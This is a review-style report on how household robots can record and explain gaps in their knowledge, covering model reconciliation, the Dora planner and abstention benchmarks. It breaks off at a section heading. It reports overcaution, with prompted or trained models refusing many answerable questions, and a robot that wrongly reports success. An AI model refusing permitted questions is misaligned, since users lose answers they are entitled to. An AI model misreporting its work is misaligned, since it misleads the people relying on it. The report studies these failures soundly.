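# How Robots Can Explain What They Do Not Know and Invite Correction

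## What a robot knows, and what an explanation of its decision is for

Explainable robotics studies how robots can give people the reasons for what they do. A robot in a home or a hospital acts on a world model, a stored record of which objects exist, where they are and what state they are in. No such record is complete or fully accurate, because the robot has not been in every room, people move things while it is elsewhere, and its software mislabels some of what its camera records. A knowledge gap is any information relevant to a decision that the world model lacks, has only as a guess, or has wrong. When a decision depends on such a gap, the explanation should show the person what the decision was based on and give her a chance to fix the gap.

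Suppose the owner of a household robot asks it for a cup, preferably the green mug. The robot brings a white cup from the draining rack. The green mug is in a cupboard whose door was shut every time the robot drove past, so the robot has never recorded what is inside. The owner asks why it did not bring the green mug.

The case is close to a real one in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026), in which a user asks why a wheelchair-mounted robot arm cannot grasp a "greenish cup". The software matches the phrase to a type of object in its database, a green mug, then finds no green mug among the objects it currently locates, and tells the user so. Besch and colleagues divide the robot's knowledge into a database of object types, a world model of the particular objects around it, and an action model of what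 each action requires. A robot may have green mugs in its database and a working routine for grasping them, and still fail because its world model lacks one entry. The owner can supply that entry in a sentence, but adding a missing object type or skill often takes an expert.

### From camera image to decision

*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for adding objects to a robot's world model. A camera supplies a colour image and depth measurements. A detector identifies possible objects, each with a label and a confidence score, and the pipeline drops any that score below 0.4. A second network outlines each remaining object's pixels. The depth readings inside the outline give the object's distance, which the pipeline combines with the robot's own position to place the object on a map of the house. To determine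 whether a mug is new or already stored, the algorithm pairs the objects in view with stored objects of the same class so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. The pipeline assumes that the map was made in advance and that someone notifies the robot whenever an object enters or leaves the home, which few households would do.

The system in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) stores the objects in a scene graph, a network with objects as nodes and spatial relations as links. It derives the relations from geometry, so a cup is "on" the rack if its centre lies above the rack's surface within some threshold. A planner then searches the possible actions for a sequence that reaches the goal. It does not use the images, and it usually has no information about how uncertain the observations were. *Probabilistic Scene Graphs* (2026) points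 out that a conventional scene graph stores a single estimate of an object's position and size when the object's node is created. The planner therefore cannot distinguish a shaky guess from a firm observation.

Errors can enter at every step. Given how the steps work, this is roughly what each would look like to someone standing in the kitchen:

| Step | What goes wrong | What the bystander sees |
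|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The camera never pointed into the cupboard | The robot ignores a mug that everyone in the house knows about |
| Detection | The mug scores below the cut-off | The robot drives past a mug in plain view |
| Labelling | The handle is out of sight and the label reads "bowl" | The robot reports no mug while facing one |
| Position | The stored point is a hand's width off | The gripper closes on air |
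| Matching | Someone moved the mug and the old entry remains | The robot goes straight to an empty shelf |
| Relations | The graph puts a mug on top of the cupboard inside it | The robot opens the door for no visible reason |
| Decision | The action model wrongly lists the gripper as full | The robot stops in front of the mug and does nothing |

Robots routinely mislabel objects. *RAG-3DSG* (2026) treats noisy or wrong captions as inevitable when the camera sees an object only from a constrained or blocked angle, and *Remember with Confidence* (2026) starts from a related problem, that descriptions of one object differ from view to view. Kolb and colleagues also measured an average position error of just under 25 centimetres per object in a simulated house where nothing had moved, though they attributed this to the simulator.

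Coverage, detection and labelling errors can all lead the robot to choose the same white cup. The owner cannot tell from the cup whether the robot failed to look, looked but missed the mug, or saw the mug and mistook it for a bowl, and each error needs a different response from her.

### Doubt about the world and doubt about words

The white cup might also have a cause outside the world model. There may be two green mugs, or the owner may call something green that the robot has recorded as turquoise. Researchers often use one word for all of these cases. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, a paper for a workshop at the Human-Robot Interaction conference in March 2026, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) quote a definition that equates uncertainty with ambiguity, and they propose distinguishing the terms by cause.

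In their account, uncertainty is the robot's incomplete knowledge. For example, a robot told to pick up the toy car from under the table may not be able to see the car, and so does not know whether it is there. An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings, such as "the apple on the table" when the table holds several apples. A concept is vague when it has no sharp boundary, so "clean this table thoroughly" doesn't specify when the table counts as clean. One request can contain all three, as in "bring me the small box from the other room later".

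This distinction affects what the robot does next. For the toy car, Sun and colleagues would have it move to get a better view. With the apples, it has to ask which one the person wants, because it already sees them all clearly and looking again would not help. The planner in *SG-CoT* (2026) also matches its response to the problem, asking one type of question when several objects fit the request and another when the object is absent.

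Sun and colleagues work from dictionary definitions and examples and report no experiment, and their categories sometimes overlap. For example, they allow for an "epistemic vagueness" that comes from the robot's limited information, then align it with uncertainty. There is still a workable test, which is whether the difficulty would remain if every cupboard were open and every object correctly labelled. If so, the difficulty is in the words; otherwise, it is uncertainty about the world.

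Uncertainty can be further divided into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the surroundings. A robot's uncertainty about what is behind a cupboard door is epistemic, because looking inside or asking the owner would resolve it. The jitter of a few millimetres in depth readings between frames is aleatoric, and so, for practical purposes, is uncertainty about whether a guest will step into the robot's path. Averaging many readings gives a better estimate of where a mug is, but the next reading will jitter as much as before. It is therefore worth asking the owner about the cupboard but not about the jitter, which she cannot reduce. Sun and colleagues also count insufficient ability as epistemic, which stretches the term, because a robot that cannot recognise glass will not learn to by looking at it again.

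### Why people ask "why"

When an owner asks why her robot did something, her question is partly about her own expectations. *Finding Uncommon Ground*, by Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, says that someone who asks this at home has usually been surprised. She expected something else and wants to know why that did not happen. If she and the robot both reason sensibly from what they believe, some of their beliefs must differ. The paper calls those differing beliefs the uncommon ground.

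In one example, a robot puts a birthday cake that has to stay cool outside on the patio table, and the robot's owner asks why. "Because it must be kept cool" is true but doesn't help, since she already knows that. The right answer depends on why she is asking. She may not have realised that the cake is too big for the fridge, or she may know this but not know how cold the patio is. Or she may know both and think that a cake doesn't belong outdoors, in which case the robot's rule should change.

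Spillner and colleagues propose that the robot choose among them by tracking which facts and rules the person has stated, witnessed or gone along with before, and mentioning the one with the least such support. No user study backs the proposal, and the green mug example shows a limitation. The method selects only from the facts and rules that the robot used. The mug's owner would be surprised that the robot has no record of the inside of the cupboard, but the method cannot select a missing record, so a robot can mention that it doesn't know something only if it has also stored the fact that it doesn't know it.

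Either the robot or the user may have outdated information. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) gives the example of a user who asks for a cold fizzy drink and sees the robot head for the pantry instead of the fridge. The reason could be that his younger brother drank the cold one that morning, in which case the user's information is outdated. Kolb and colleagues simulate a more drastic case, in which a person comes home to find most of the household's objects moved, and the robot works out which objects' locations she is still wrong about.

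### Explanation as model reconciliation

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) gave a mathematical form to the idea that explanations should close a gap between two sets of beliefs. They objected that planning systems justified their plans in a "soliloquy", using only their own model. Their approach uses two models, where M^R is the robot's model of the task and M^H is the person's approximation of it. They assume the robot has M^H. Each model contains a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions with their requirements, effects and costs.

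Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot picks a plan π\* that is the cheapest by its own lights:

C(π\*, M^R) = C\*(M^R)

The plan puzzles the person when she can think of a better one:

C(π\*, M^H) > C\*(M^H)

To explain the plan, the robot breaks both models into single statements, such as "at the start, f is true" or "action a requires f". It then searches for changes to the person's model that produce a model M′ in which the plan is optimal, meaning that C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′). The smallest such set of changes is the minimally complete explanation.

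Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which must tuck in the arm and lower its torso before it drives. A person who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and wonders why it also tucks in its arm. Telling her that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the robot's plan the best plan in her model too. But this explanation leaves out that driving also requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. If she later learns only that driving requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate crouching movement, and the explanation will no longer work. An explanation that still works after she learns such facts is usually longer, and they also define the shortest explanation of this kind.

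A minimal explanation can be much shorter than telling the person everything. In test problems from two standard planning domains, with ten differences between the models, the minimal explanations contained one to three statements. In a third domain, with five differences, they contained four or five. But the search for a minimal explanation takes much longer as the differences increase. On one problem, it took about 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

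People do not always prefer to give brief explanations. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a later user study by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues under the same main title, participants played the robot and explained routes to a teammate who had a faulty map. The twelve who were not told to be brief clearly preferred to pass on every difference between the maps, possibly because there were few differences.

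### The premise that the robot is right

The 2017 definition requires every change to the person's model to agree with the robot's model, so the robot may add only what its own model contains and delete only what its own model lacks. In the mug example, the owner's model contains the statement "the green mug is in the cupboard" and the robot's does not. If the models agree on everything else, the only change that makes the white cup the best choice in her model is deleting that statement. The formally correct explanation therefore requires her to give up a true belief. This happens because a classical planner treats whatever its model does not list as false, so the robot plans as if the mug were not in the cupboard, even though it never looked inside.

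*Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) states that the robot assumes its model is correct. A footnote adds that if the robot knew otherwise, "it should have updated it in the first place". That is fair for a known mistake, but it does not cover a known gap. The robot can have a record that it never saw inside the cupboard and still be unable to fill the gap, because the owner has the missing information.

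Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot's model is correct, but they mention that a person might use further dialogue to update it, and that an explanation may have to account for several possible models when nobody knows the truth. Their user study was set in search and rescue, where the assumption is reasonable because the robot is inside the damaged building and the human commander has the old floor plan. In a home, the owner usually knows more than the robot, having lived with the same cupboard for years.

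Most later work relaxed a different assumption, that the robot has access to the person's model. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes the extensions up to then mainly as ways of relaxing this assumption, and *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) gives a method for a robot that does not know what the person's model contains. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines an explanation as an update to the human's model. Besch and colleagues point out that such methods could therefore explain a robot's mistaken belief but gave the person no way to correct it. Their own system lets the user overwrite that belief.

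### Trust that fits the robot

Papers on robot explanation often give trust as the reason to explain. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the robot when something is at stake. Reliance is actually depending on it, for example by accepting its report that there is no green mug instead of opening the cupboard to check. Trust and reliance can differ, since someone in a hurry may act on a report she half believes.

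A robot is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it attaches 80 per cent confidence to a hundred statements about where things are, about eighty should be true. A person's trust is also called calibrated when it matches how reliable the robot is at the task in question. A well-calibrated robot does not guarantee calibrated trust, because its owner may never hear the confidence figure or may not know how to interpret it. Her reliance is appropriate when she follows the robot where it is right and does not follow it where it is wrong.

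The highest possible trust is the wrong target, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a robot answers a hundred questions about where things are and gets thirty wrong. An owner who trusts every answer is misled thirty times. An owner who trusts none is never misled, but she has to check all hundred answers and so gains nothing from asking. Now suppose the robot flags the answers that depend on places it has not seen, and that these include twenty-five of the thirty wrong answers and ten right ones. An owner who checks only the flagged answers makes thirty-five checks and is misled five times. She is better served than the first owner because she trusts those thirty-five answers less.

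People may initially trust robots more than they should. Sakai and Nagai list among people's common beliefs about robots that a robot "will not lie" and that "its knowledge is always correct". An owner who holds the second belief will take "there is no green mug" as a fact about her kitchen, though the robot only has a list that doesn't include one. This report later covers experiments on whether admitting this reduces her trust in the robot.

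## Recording and recognising what the robot does not know

### Closed and open worlds

When the owner asks about the green mug, the robot's software searches the world model for a matching entry. It finds a white cup on the draining rack, a kettle on the counter and two plates on the table, but no green mug. The robot's conclusion depends on a rule that its programmers chose.

Classical planners follow the closed-world assumption, which treats anything unlisted as false. This works for a train timetable because someone has entered every train, so if the timetable shows no 9.40, no train leaves at 9.40. The assumption also keeps a planner's job manageable, because nobody could list everything that a kitchen does not contain. But nobody has entered every object in the house, so a robot with no entry for a green mug may wrongly conclude that there isn't one, and tell this to a woman who drank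 from it yesterday.

In an open-world model, "The green mug is in the cupboard" can be true, false or unknown, and it stays unknown until the robot gets some evidence. Until then, the robot can say "I have not looked in that cupboard", which is true and which the owner can act on.

The robot should treat missing entries as false for places it has inspected properly and as unknown everywhere else. Under a purely open-world rule, which treats every missing entry as unknown, it could inspect the kitchen table, find only the two plates, and still have to say that it does not know whether a mug is there. To tell the two cases apart, it needs a record of where it has looked, which a plain list of objects does not contain.

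### What the world model has to record

Part of that record comes from geometry. If a laser beam travels three metres and hits a wall, the robot learns that those three metres are empty and that there is a surface at the end, but nothing about what lies behind the surface. A map built from such beams can therefore distinguish unseen space from empty space. *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds* (Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues, 2015) describes a mobile robot called Dora that also adds a "place-holder", an entry that stands for missing information, to its map for each nearby spot it has not yet driven to. A cupboard appears on a floor map as a solid block, so the robot should similarly store the cupboard's interior as a separate place, marked as never seen.

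The robot should also record when it last saw each object and when it last looked at each place. An entry that puts the mug on the desk is good evidence after five minutes but poor evidence after a week, whereas a week-old entry for the fridge is still good. If the robot saw the mug on the desk on Monday and a bare desk on Tuesday, the mug has moved, but if it has not been back since Monday, it can't tell whether the mug is still there. Dora's map, as Hanheide and colleagues describe it, has no such dates. These dates matter little in a search of about twenty minutes, but a household robot works from the same map for months.

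The robot should also record where each belief came from. Hanheide and colleagues label Dora's beliefs as innate, sensed, inferred or assumed, and a household robot should also mark what people have told it. A correct answer does not show that a robot has observed what it describes. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent controlled by a vision-language model had to travel through several rooms and then answer questions about what was there. In 200 episodes it never reached its target, yet it answered 45.5 per cent of the questions correctly, within 0.1 points of the same model's score with no images. When the experimenters replayed the intended route for the agent, its score rose to 57.4 per cent. Most of its apparent observations could therefore have come from the wording of the questions, the answer choices and general knowledge of homes. A robot that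 says the mug is in the cupboard because mugs usually are may well be right, but its owner should be able to find out that it has not seen the mug.

Finally, the robot should mark its assumptions. When planning, it may have assumed that the cupboard holds only plates because the one beside it does, but the cupboard's contents are still unknown. If the software records "plates only" in the world model as an ordinary fact, the model no longer shows that the contents are unknown, and the robot cannot mention this in later explanations.

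With these records, the robot can check whether it has the evidence a question calls for before answering. *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (2026) uses such a check to measure how much evidence a scene graph has kept, and calls the result answerability. The check relies on hand-written rules for eight fixed forms of question, such as whether an object exists or how many there are. Free-form questions, such as "why didn't you bring the green mug?", have no matching rule.

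### How Dora plans around missing facts

Dora's architecture shows what a robot can do with such marks. Hanheide and colleagues divide its knowledge into three layers. The instance layer holds facts about this building, such as which rooms Dora has found and what is in them. The default layer holds general knowledge, such as that a meeting room contains a magazine with probability 0.8, along with the normal effects of each action. The diagnostic layer adds ways in which actions can fail, and lets Dora propose new general rules. Dora uses this layer only after a failure, because planning around every possible mishap would take too long. For the mug, the instance layer would record that a cupboard is to the left of the sink, the default layer would hold the rule that kitchen cupboards often contain mugs, and the diagnostic layer would include the possibility that a search fails because the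 object is inside something.

Facts take the form of variables with values, such as the position of the magazine. Every variable can also have the value "unknown", which is where it starts. The planner then uses two further statements:

- K(v): the robot knows the value of v.
- A(v, x): the planner has assumed that v has the value x.

K lets the planner reason about knowledge the robot does not have yet. Opening a cupboard would make K(contents of cupboard) true whatever is inside, so the planner can include that action to gain the knowledge. With A, the planner can assume a missing value and proceed. Assumptions must not contradict known facts or each other, and the planner has to make them all at the start of the plan, before any physical action.

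In the running example of Hanheide and colleagues, someone switches on the robot Dora in an unfamiliar office and tells it to find a copy of *AI Magazine*. Its map has one place and two place-holders. Its model contains no magazine, so a closed-world planner could not plan a search for one. Dora's planner assumes that one of the place-holders leads to a meeting room (probability 0.3) and that this room contains a magazine (0.8). It names the imagined room and magazine so that the rest of the plan can refer to them, then plans for Dora to drive to the room and search it. The probability that all the assumptions hold is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

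To choose between plans, the planner minimises

c(π) = Σ c(aᵢ) + (1 − Π ρ(aᵢ)) · R

where c(aᵢ) is the cost of each step in plan π, ρ(aᵢ) is the probability that the step succeeds, and R is the reward for reaching the goal. The second term is a penalty for relying on unlikely assumptions. Driving to the place-holder and searching there costs 207. Dora could save 2 by assuming that the room it is already in is the meeting room, but it gives that only a 0.24 chance, so the plan's probability falls to 0.24 × 0.8, or about 0.19. If R were 1,000 (a made-up figure), the totals would be about 964 for driving on and 1,013 for staying, so Dora would drive on.

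After each action, Dora updates its map and replans if the old plan no longer fits. Its assumptions are temporary and specific to the task, so it doesn't guess what is in rooms that have nothing to do with magazines. A household robot has many gaps in its knowledge, and the assumptions in its plan identify a few that its decision depended on.

### Explaining a failed search

Suppose Dora searches the meeting room and then the office and finds no magazine. When no remaining plan is likely enough to succeed to justify the effort, Dora declares that the task has failed and sets itself the goal of explaining why.

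Dora starts from what Hanheide and colleagues call surprises, facts that it observed but its plan had not predicted. The plan predicted that Dora would know the magazine's position after the search, but Dora did not. An explanation is a new set of assumptions under which the same actions would have led to what Dora observed. To find one, the planner adds candidate assumptions before the actions Dora has already carried out and replays the sequence in its model. It keeps a candidate set if the replay ends with no magazine found. In the example, it assumes that meeting rooms have containers, that such containers have magazines in them, that this meeting room has a container and that the magazine is inside it.

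The planner could pass this test more easily by withdrawing its original assumption about where the magazine was. With the position unknown, the search would not have been expected to succeed, so the failure would be formally explained. Hanheide and colleagues call this explanation by omission and trace it to an implicit closed-world assumption in the action models, which treat an unknown condition as unmet. They reject such explanations because the magazine's actual location, not Dora's ignorance of it, made the search fail. They therefore require the explanation to give a definite value to every initially unknown variable that could have affected the outcome.

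That is right for a failed search, but it would be wrong for the mug, because the owner is asking about a decision. The robot never went to the cupboard because its world model had nothing about the inside, so "I have not seen inside that cupboard" gives the actual cause. The robot can also say that the mug may be in the cupboard, if it makes clear that this is a guess.

Dora then checks its explanation. By this point it has usually run out of places to look, so it plans to ask someone. It assumes that there is a person in the room, looks for one, and asks whether the room has a container, whether the container has a magazine in it, and whether both are typical. A yes about this room updates the instance layer, and a yes about what is typical updates the default layer. Dora accepts the answers as true, so a lie would lead it to a wrong conclusion, as Hanheide and colleagues note. It also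 cannot plan a way to check the explanation that the object does not exist.

### How well it worked

Hanheide and colleagues ran Dora 46 times on a floor with two offices, a corridor and a meeting room, and 31 runs succeeded. Searches for the magazine succeeded in 11 of 21 runs. Some failures, such as two flat batteries, had nothing to do with knowledge.

For seven further runs, the researchers hid the magazine on a shelf in the meeting room so that the search would fail. Dora produced explanations in six runs and ran out of memory in the other. Its most probable explanation was close to the truth in only two of them, where it put the magazine inside something in the meeting room. In another two, it gave the closed-world answer that the magazine did not exist. In one of these, Dora was sure that it had searched an office and less sure that there was a meeting room. Offices rarely contain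 magazines, so it gave a probability of 0.82 to the assumption that there was none.

In one of the ordinary searches, Dora failed to drive to a place-holder and deleted it from the map, which ended the exploration. A robot can therefore lose its record of what it does not know, since the deletion made a place Dora had not yet visited look as if nothing were there. In another run, Dora mistook something else for the magazine and reported success. It never looked for an explanation because its records showed no failure.

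Hanheide and colleagues tested the check with a person least. They did two runs with typed answers, and Dora completed all four questions in one and stopped after two in the other. They also set part of Dora's general knowledge by hand, linking meeting rooms with magazines, because Dora could recognise only objects with flat surfaces and they had no better example. The experiments show that one planner can assume, explain and check, but not how often its explanations would be true in a home.

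### Robots that extend their own knowledge

Jeremy Wyatt, one of Dora's designers, defines self-understanding as having explicit representations of some incompleteness in one's own knowledge, a definition quoted in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026). A self-extending system can also fill in what is missing. Dora does both when it marks a position as unknown and then asks about it. Marfil and colleagues also cite Dora's architecture as an example of work whose explanations suit the robot better than the person. Its raw output consists of lines such as "object-not-in-room magazine room0 office", which someone has to turn into English.

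Their review describes another way to find gaps, starting from what the robot senses. A robot is following a person while carrying a box on a tray. It hits a pothole it had not seen, and the box falls off. The robot has been simulating its surroundings as it moves, and its motion sensor readings do not match the level tray that the simulation predicted. It collects possible causes from its general knowledge or from a language model, replays the last few seconds in the simulator with each cause in turn, and compares the simulated readings with the real ones. It adds the cause that fits best to its knowledge and can tell the person, who may confirm or reject it.

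The pothole is an imagined case, and Marfil and colleagues report no test of the whole sequence. Their count of publications stops in January 2024, so the review is a weak guide to more recent work. The larger problem for the mug is that the method relies on readings that differ from the robot's predictions. A robot that drives past a closed cupboard every day can get the readings it predicted for years, so the first sign of a gap will be the owner's question. The robot could recognise the gap earlier only if it had recorded that it had not seen inside the cupboard.

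### Five gaps behind one white cup

With these records the robot can tell apart several reasons for bringing the white cup. Each supports a different true statement.

| Gap | What the robot has stored | What it can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen place | The inside of the cupboard, marked as never observed | "I have never seen inside that cupboard." |
| Unrecognised object | Something on the shelf with the label "bowl" | "I looked along the shelf and did not recognise a green mug." |
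| Doubtful attribute | A mug that came out green in one view and grey in another | "There is a mug on the shelf, but I can't tell if it is green." |
| Outdated fact | The green mug on the desk, last seen on Monday | "I last saw the green mug on the desk, on Monday." |
| Untested assumption | The cupboard, assumed to hold only plates | "I assumed that the cupboard held only plates. I have not checked." |

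None of these supports the claim that there is no green mug. At most, the robot can say that it found none in the places it has inspected, and name those places.

An unrecognised object is the hardest gap to notice. An unseen cupboard has an unknown value in the model and an old sighting has an old date, but a mug mislabelled "bowl" has a complete, recent entry with the camera as its source. Sometimes a low detection score, or labels that differ between views, can help the robot estimate how doubtful the entry is. When the software gives the wrong label a high score in every view, the robot has no such sign. "I did not recognise a green mug" is still true in that case, because it describes what the robot managed to do, and the owner can reply that the bowl is her mug.

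The gaps can also occur together. The robot may have seen inside the cupboard a month ago, recorded only plates, and assumed today that nothing had changed. A truthful answer includes both the old observation and the assumption: "When I last saw inside, a month ago, there were only plates, and I assumed that was still so." If the owner bought the mug last week, she will see the problem at once.

### How often vision-language models notice a gap

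Many newer robots have no explicit marks of this kind. They pass camera images and a question to a vision-language model and report its answer, so the model has to detect when the images do not contain the answer. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark called AbstainEQA to test whether models do this. In one example, similar to the mug case, an elderly person asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, and a robot that has never been in the bathroom replies that it is dry.

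The researchers first checked how often the problem would come up. Fifty people without expert knowledge watched indoor videos filmed from a robot's point of view and wrote 500 questions for the robot. Two annotators then tried to answer each question from the video, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators found that 32.4 per cent of the questions lacked context needed for an answer. The participants saw unfamiliar rooms on a screen, so the share might differ for people asking about their own homes.

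Wu and colleagues give five reasons for a robot to abstain from answering a question. The question may require a physical action, such as opening a box (they call this actionability limitation). The robot's observations may lack the information, as with "who put the vase on the table?". The question may rest on a false presupposition, such as asking what the teddy bear on the bed is made of when there is no teddy bear. It may fit several objects, as with "what is on the white cabinet?" in a room with two white cabinets. Or it may depend on taste. The first three reasons concern the world, but the last two come from the wording of the question, so the robot could not resolve them by opening every cupboard.

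The question "Why didn't you bring the green mug?" presupposes that there is a green mug, which may be false. To reject a presupposition like this, the robot needs evidence that the object is absent, such as a clear view of the whole bed, rather than just a missing entry in its records.

For the benchmark, annotators wrote 1,636 questions that call for abstention, and Wu and colleagues paired them with 1,636 answerable ones from an existing set. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model did abstain. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall recall, at 42.79 per cent, against 91.17 per cent for people. GPT-4o reached 32.09 per cent, the newer GPT-5 only 22.19 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 just 1.04 per cent. Recall also depended heavily on the reason for abstaining:

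| Reason to abstain | Lowest model (%) | Highest model (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information unavailable | 2.6 | 86.3 | 99.1 |
| Physical action needed | 1.2 | 60.9 | 98.7 |
| False presupposition | 0.9 | 39.7 | 94.2 |
| Matter of taste | 0.3 | 15.1 | 75.2 |
| Several objects fit | 0.0 | 10.6 | 88.6 |

GPT-4o judged the answers under a strict rule that counted any candidate answer, however hedged, as a failure to abstain. "Probably in the cupboard, but I haven't looked" would have failed, although it is a good answer for a robot to give. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect the models' tendency to offer a best guess. The scores still show that the models seldom withheld an answer when they should have.

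Telling a model that it may abstain can make it abstain more often without making it much better at judging when it should. With a short instruction of this kind, the recall of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, rose from 28.6 to 75.9 per cent, but its precision, the share of its abstentions that were warranted, fell from 76.9 to 56.8 per cent. Half of the questions were answerable, so the share of those it refused must have risen from about 9 to about 58 per cent. Its overall accuracy at telling answerable from unanswerable questions stayed near 60 per cent. With more detailed instructions, an agent that explored before answering reached a recall of 99.5 per cent by refusing almost everything. Letting models reason at length before answering also helped little, and it lowered the recall of the larger Qwen models.

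Further training on examples raised the small Qwen model's recall from 26.9 to 83.3 per cent and improved its precision, but the trained models had learned which wordings tend to go with unanswerable questions. Recall did not change when Wu and colleagues replaced the images with random ones. A version trained without any images reached 86.1 per cent, and a simple classifier that only weighed the words in the question reached 85.1 per cent. Asked "what shape is the mirror?", one trained model gave the same reply whether the room had one mirror or several. This is a weakness of the benchmark as well as the training, because a system can score well on these questions without using the images.

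Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, and nobody appears to have published AbstainEQA results for models from 2026. The closest evidence comes from related tests such as *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), which reports results on spatial questions where something blocks the view or the camera angle is misleading. No model had both precision and recall above 55 per cent in either situation, so the models that abstained more often did so on many questions they should have answered.

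In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on instructions instead of questions. They paired single images with 6,069 instructions that the robot should not carry out as given. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0 per cent of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, on 16.5 per cent. On average the models abstained 41.3 per cent of the time when the object was missing from the image, but only 2.6 per cent when several objects fitted the instruction. Guidance and examples raised the Google robotics model's abstention rate to 93.6 per cent on a smaller set. Because every item called for abstention, a model that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent, so the test can't show whether the improvement came with the over-refusal that Wu and colleagues found.

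The test also treats an object as missing if it is not in the picture. In 287 cases, GPT 5.4 failed because it planned to search for the missing object and then pick it up. Searching is sensible for a mug behind a cupboard door, and Dora does much the same when it looks for a magazine it has never seen. According to Yeke and colleagues, GPT 5.4's mistake in these cases was assuming that it would find the object. Dora marks that as an assumption, so if the search fails, it can drop the assumption and tell someone that it had made it.

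## Measuring doubt and choosing whether to act, look again or ask

A record of where the robot has looked can show that it has never seen inside the cupboard, but not that its software has mistaken a mug for a bowl. To catch such errors, the robot needs a measure of how doubtful each entry is and a rule for deciding whether to act anyway, look again or ask someone. *3D Scene Graphs*, a survey by Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026), notes that researchers have paid little attention to how graphs of changing scenes should represent uncertainty.

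### Scoring disagreement between captions

If a vision-language model describes one object as a green mug from the left and a metal bowl from the right, at least one description is wrong. *Remember with Confidence* turns this into a number. Its system, UQ-DAAAM, comes from MIT and extends DAAAM, which builds a scene graph from video and attaches a written caption to each object. DAAAM captions one camera frame per object. UQ-DAAAM captions three and computes a score from them:

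1. A text encoder converts each caption into a vector, a list of numbers, and scales it to length 1. Captions with similar meanings give vectors that point in similar directions.
2. The system multiplies each vector by a weight γ = exp(α(1 − p)), where p is the average probability that the captioning model gave to the words it wrote. With α = 1, a caption whose every word the model was sure of has a weight of 1, and a caption with p = 0.5 has a weight of about 1.65.
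3. The weighted vectors become the columns of a matrix Z, from which the system computes S = ZᵀZ + λI. The small constant λ keeps the next step defined when two captions are identical.
4. The score is u = log det(S).

The determinant measures how much space the vectors span. Two arrows enclose a thin sliver when they point almost the same way and a square when they are at right angles. The more the captions disagree, the larger u becomes.

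For two captions with weights of 1 and similarity s, the formula reduces to u = log((1 + λ)² − s²). With λ = 0.1, the captions "a green mug" and "a dark green mug", which have a similarity of 0.95, give u = log(1.21 − 0.9025) ≈ −1.18. "A green mug" and "a metal bowl", with a similarity of 0.30, give u = log(1.21 − 0.09) ≈ 0.11. (The experiments used a far smaller λ, 10⁻⁸, which would make the scores about −2.33 and −0.09.) The weights also affect the score. If the model wrote the two similar captions with p = 0.5, their score would rise from −1.18 to about 0.24, above the 0.11 for the two confident captions that disagree.

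UQ-DAAAM then rechecks the objects with the highest scores. For each one, it captions up to two more of the recorded frames in which the object is visible. This second look takes little effort because the robot does not drive anywhere, but it cannot show a side of the mug that the camera never recorded.

The best frame to add would be the one whose caption lowers u the most, but the system would have to caption every frame to find it. Instead, it uses a quality score that DAAAM already computes, which is high when the object is large and near the centre of the picture. The researchers prove that a higher-scoring frame is at least as likely to lower u as a lower-scoring one. The proof assumes that higher-scoring frames tend to give captions that are more confident and closer to the existing ones, which is most of the conclusion.

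Finally, a language model merges the captions into one description. Later captions override the first three. If only the first three disagree, the description keeps both versions, such as "white or gray", so an owner who asks about the mug can still learn that its colour was in doubt.

### What the score improved

The researchers tested UQ-DAAAM on recordings of outdoor drives of up to 1.64 kilometres, with questions about what the camera had passed, where and when. They compared four ways of spending the same budget of extra captions, counting an object as resolved if its u started above a threshold and ended below it:

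| Where the extra captions went | Doubtful objects resolved (%) | Descriptive questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (plain DAAAM) | – | 71.1 |
| Random objects | 5.6 | 71.6 |
| Objects with poor frames | 34.2 | 73.8 |
| Objects with high u | 92.3 | 76.1 |

Answers improved by five percentage points, but more than half of that gain could be achieved without u, by recaptioning objects that the camera had captured poorly. The average location error fell from 41.75 to 37.84 metres, but on the longest recordings it rose from 53.47 to 58.94 metres. A kitchen would be a different test because the objects are smaller and the distances far shorter.

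The 92.3 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because u was used both to choose the objects and to measure the result. Random refinement spread its captions over all objects, so many doubtful ones would have received none. Part of the fall in u is also automatic. A new caption changes u by log(γ² + λ − η), where η measures how much of the new caption the earlier ones already account for. When the model's confidence in its words is high, γ is close to 1 and the expression in brackets is usually below 1, so u falls. For example, if a third caption is added to the two with a similarity of 0.30, and has the same similarity to each of them, u drops from 0.11 to 0.08 even though the disagreement remains unresolved. The researchers normalise their scores but describe no correction for the number of captions.

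### When every caption is wrong

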